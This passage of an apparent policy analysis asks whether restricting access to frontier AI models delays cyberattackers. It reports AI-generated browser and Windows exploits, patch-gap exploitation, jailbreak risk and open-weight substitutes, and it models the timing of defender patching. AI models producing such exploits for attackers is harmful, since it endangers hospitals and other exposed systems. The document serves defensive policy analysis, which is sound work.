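A skilled attacker can make up some of the difference with better software around the model, as Riegler's experiment showed with a tiny model. Riegler and colleagues also describe a much larger project by Liu and colleagues, in which software repeatedly redesigned the harness around an open-weight model and ran it against a production web browser. The system found ten previously unknown flaws. The browser's maker confirmed all of them, and two let an attacker escape the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer.

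That project used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $65,000, which a state or a successful ransomware gang could afford but a curious teenager could not. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding flaws, notes that users of open-weight models avoid the bill for a hosted model but must cover computing, engineering, maintenance and checking results. Professional attackers already have the staff for much of this work.

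In the published tests, harnesses have not closed the gap on the hardest work. The security company Irregular found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks much better than GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records no verified solution on its hardest set of challenges. AISI did little to tune its harness for the open-weight models it tested in July, and thinks its results slightly understate what those models can do.

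### Do restrictions buy useful time?

Supporters of restrictions argue that a delay lets defenders use the best models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar models. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Opponents argue that the delay is short, that skilled attackers are the first to find substitutes, and that defenders left out of the access programmes lose the most.

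Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the second view in June. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, had urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks, which Uren read as a sign that the agencies no longer thought they could keep these capabilities from malicious actors. The debate was not yet moot, however, because a month later the best closed models were still writing exploits that Kimi K3 could not.

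Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the disagreement mathematically. Under a restriction, members of each group wait a random time for an adequate substitute, such as a stolen copy or a rival's model. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that a member still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Commey assumes, rather than measures, baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after one year. Nearly all opportunistic attackers, who don't look for substitutes, would also still lack one.

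In Commey's model, the restriction delays beginners most, defenders less, and skilled attackers least. Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release their AI models, because a release would also help beginners and would be irreversible. The model assumes that each group searches for a substitute independently, but when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, every group got one on the same day, much sooner than the average wait of more than a year that Commey's rates imply.

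Commey's condition for a useful head start is that the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that one of them succeeds is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's rate for sophisticated attackers and two head starts from this year. GPT-5.6's trusted partners had about 12 days before the government cleared a wider launch. Mythos 5's first users had about five months before a matching open-weight model appeared, which for this purpose had the same effect as a public release.

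| Average time a defender needs | Chance of success with 12 days | Chance of success with five months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6% | 48% |
| One month | 32% | 92% |

A five-month delay is valuable to a defender who can repair systems in a month, but a 12-day delay does little for anyone who needs longer than that. The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly arguing about different defenders. Restrictions can give a large software company time to make repairs, but a hospital that takes a year to update its equipment will still be exposed when the delay ends.

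Others doubt that the danger was as great as the restrictions implied. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) revisits his earlier claim that a leak of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends but not caused a step change in risk. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Mythos. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely stands by his claim, but he is nervous about it and now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* records a similar argument from sceptics, who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

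GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence about what restrictions achieve, because the public version had safeguards. GLM-5.3 is a better test. Z.ai was worried enough about the model's hacking ability that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to do more safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). No catastrophe has followed, which counts against the most alarming predictions, but the model may still have done harm. Britain's NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though nobody has shown how much of it, if any, came from GLM-5.3.

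A broader review gives neither side a clear win. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considered how AI might change each one. He found no single answer to which side AI will help, and describes his assessments as preliminary. Several of the arguments bear directly on what a government should require:

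- Attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to strike and when. Blocking most of them may therefore not save a particular victim.
- An attack takes time, which gives defenders a chance to notice it. If AI speeds up the attack, defenders lose some of that chance.
- Defenders design and can observe their own networks. They benefit from this only if they separate important systems and read the logs.
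- Defenders must keep their systems running and get internal approval for changes, so they often repair flaws slowly.

Access restrictions don't help with the last two points, but duties on the organisations that attackers target can.

### Duties that make attacks less valuable

When a software maker publishes a security fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. Attackers can use what they learn to break into systems until users install the fix. Exploiting this period, called the patch gap, used to take scarce expertise.

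*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. The model produced working exploits for six recent releases at about $1,000 each, with no human input. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers worked in an offline test environment and could not repeat the result with Chrome. As Lambert points out, a real attacker would also have to get victims to visit the page.

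Anthropic ran similar tests with Mythos Preview, which built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These attacks turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

The Firefox and Windows results support different duties. In Lee's Firefox test, the fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so no bank could have installed them. A government can require the suppliers it buys from to deliver a fix within, say, two days of publishing its code. Where the fix is already available, as with a Windows update, the duty belongs to the organisation that has to install it.

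AI makes a duty to install security fixes quickly more valuable. Suppose a hospital installs fixes 30 days after their release and an attacker needs 20 days to turn a fix into an exploit. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. Installing fixes within seven days would reduce it to six.

AISI's ranges provide some evidence that better defences also work against open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded three times on the basic version of "Doing Life", once on the harder version and never on Zero Energy. The ranges differ in more than their security, so these results don't isolate the effect of better defences. Zero Energy's defences also failed to stop GPT-6 Astra, and Martin reports that the NCSC thinks open-weight models will probably match today's closed frontier in 2027. Defences will therefore have to keep improving,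 as will restrictions.

In the displacement example, a defensive duty that made 20% of all attacks fail would reduce total uplift from 88 to about 70. If open-weight models were worth 0.9, the duty would still remove 20% of the uplift, while the identity check would remove only 13%. Using both measures would reduce the original 88 to about 53, a drop of 40%.

Attackers can respond to a security requirement by choosing a less protected target. A rule only for banks might send thieves to hospitals, so requirements should start with the systems whose failure would hurt the most people. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, proposes putting critical infrastructure on a "binding readiness clock". Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and would profit from such a rule, but a deadline would address the slow repairs that make other preparation less useful.

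A strict deadline for updates could cause harm. A faulty update can stop a hospital's scanners, and some old equipment no longer receives updates. A workable rule would set the shortest deadline for flaws attackers can reach from the internet, allow time to test updates for other flaws, and let an organisation disconnect a system it can't repair.

Governments could also require operators of critical systems to scan their own software with AI. This would find flaws that have no patch yet, which faster patching cannot address. But in OpenAI's work with open-source projects, repairs have lagged behind discoveries, so a duty to scan could lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws. The duty should therefore cover repairs too.

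The cheapest model may not be the cheapest way to comply. Suppose one model costs $2,000 and produces 100 reports, while another costs $200 and produces 400, and both sets contain the same 50 real flaws. If staff spend $50 checking each report, the first costs $7,000 in total and the second $20,200. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* likewise recommends comparing the total cost of reaching a given quality. It also describes a role for open-weight models in examining private code that an organisation can't send to an outside company. A small hospital that fails a developer's vetting could use one this way, but a rule against open-weight models would prevent that.

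### Comparing the requirements

The table compares the main requirements. Judgements marked M rest on tests or recorded cases, those marked A on an analogy with another technology, and those marked R on reasoning alone.

| Requirement | Route it closes | Attackers it hinders most | How easily they can switch | Burden on defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting customers for less guarded models | Attackers' own accounts (R) | Novices, and criminals without a respectable front (R) | Easily for weakly defended targets, hardly at all for hardened ones (M) | High, since unvetted testers get mostly refusals (M) |
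| Short-lived keys, spending caps and secure logins | Stolen access (M) | Criminals and activists (M) | Fairly easily, to a careless victim's key or an open-weight model (R) | Low (R) |
| Independent tests of a seller's safeguards, with repairs for all customers | Jailbreaks (R) | Novices (R) | Easily, to a model that refuses nothing (M) | Moderate, because stricter safeguards raise more false alarms (M) |
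| Limits on targets, and a second person's approval | Insiders and hijacked agents (R) | Insiders, and outsiders who take over an agent (R) | Insiders easily, with a private account or their own model (R) | Low for technical limits, high for approvals (R) |
| Identity checks on customers who rent servers | Open-weight models on rented machines (R) | Criminals without their own hardware (R) | Easily, if some hosts don't check, as with DNA suppliers (A) | Low, and mostly on hosting companies (A) |
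| Faster patching | None, but known flaws become less useful on every route (M) | All, including states, when they use known flaws (R) | With more effort, to unknown flaws or slower targets (R) | High where updates can interrupt essential services (R) |
| AI-assisted scanning, with a duty to repair | None, but fewer unknown flaws remain (R) | States and skilled criminals (R) | With difficulty, to flaws that the scan missed (R) | High, because repairs lag behind discoveries (M) |

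Most judgements about which attackers the requirements would hinder are based on reasoning rather than direct evidence, because AISI's tests involve no human attackers. A useful experiment would give people of different skill levels a restricted model, an open-weight model or no AI, and compare how far each group got against the same target.

Faster patching of critical systems probably reduces uplift the most, because it affects every route and every kind of attacker. But it is expensive, and it does not stop an attacker who has tricked an employee into revealing a password. Securing keys comes next, mainly because it is cheap and saves organisations from large bills.

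Vetting is harder to rank because its value depends on the model and changes within months. Vetting for GPT-6 Astra could still keep attackers from breaking into hardened networks, since no open-weight model has completed Zero Energy. Vetting for Mythos 5 now prevents much less, at least against targets like "Doing Life", but still delays or turns away honest testers. A government that required vetting should therefore review the requirement whenever a new open-weight model appears, and drop it for any restricted model that the new model matches on the attacks that caused the concern.

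Checks on customers affect states least, because states can train their own models, pay for elaborate harnesses and set up respectable companies to apply for access. Even so, the suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's report used an ordinary commercial Claude model, perhaps because it was better than their alternatives or more convenient. Closing their accounts would have hindered them somewhat, but faster repairs and better detection at the organisations they targeted would have helped no matter which model the spies used next.
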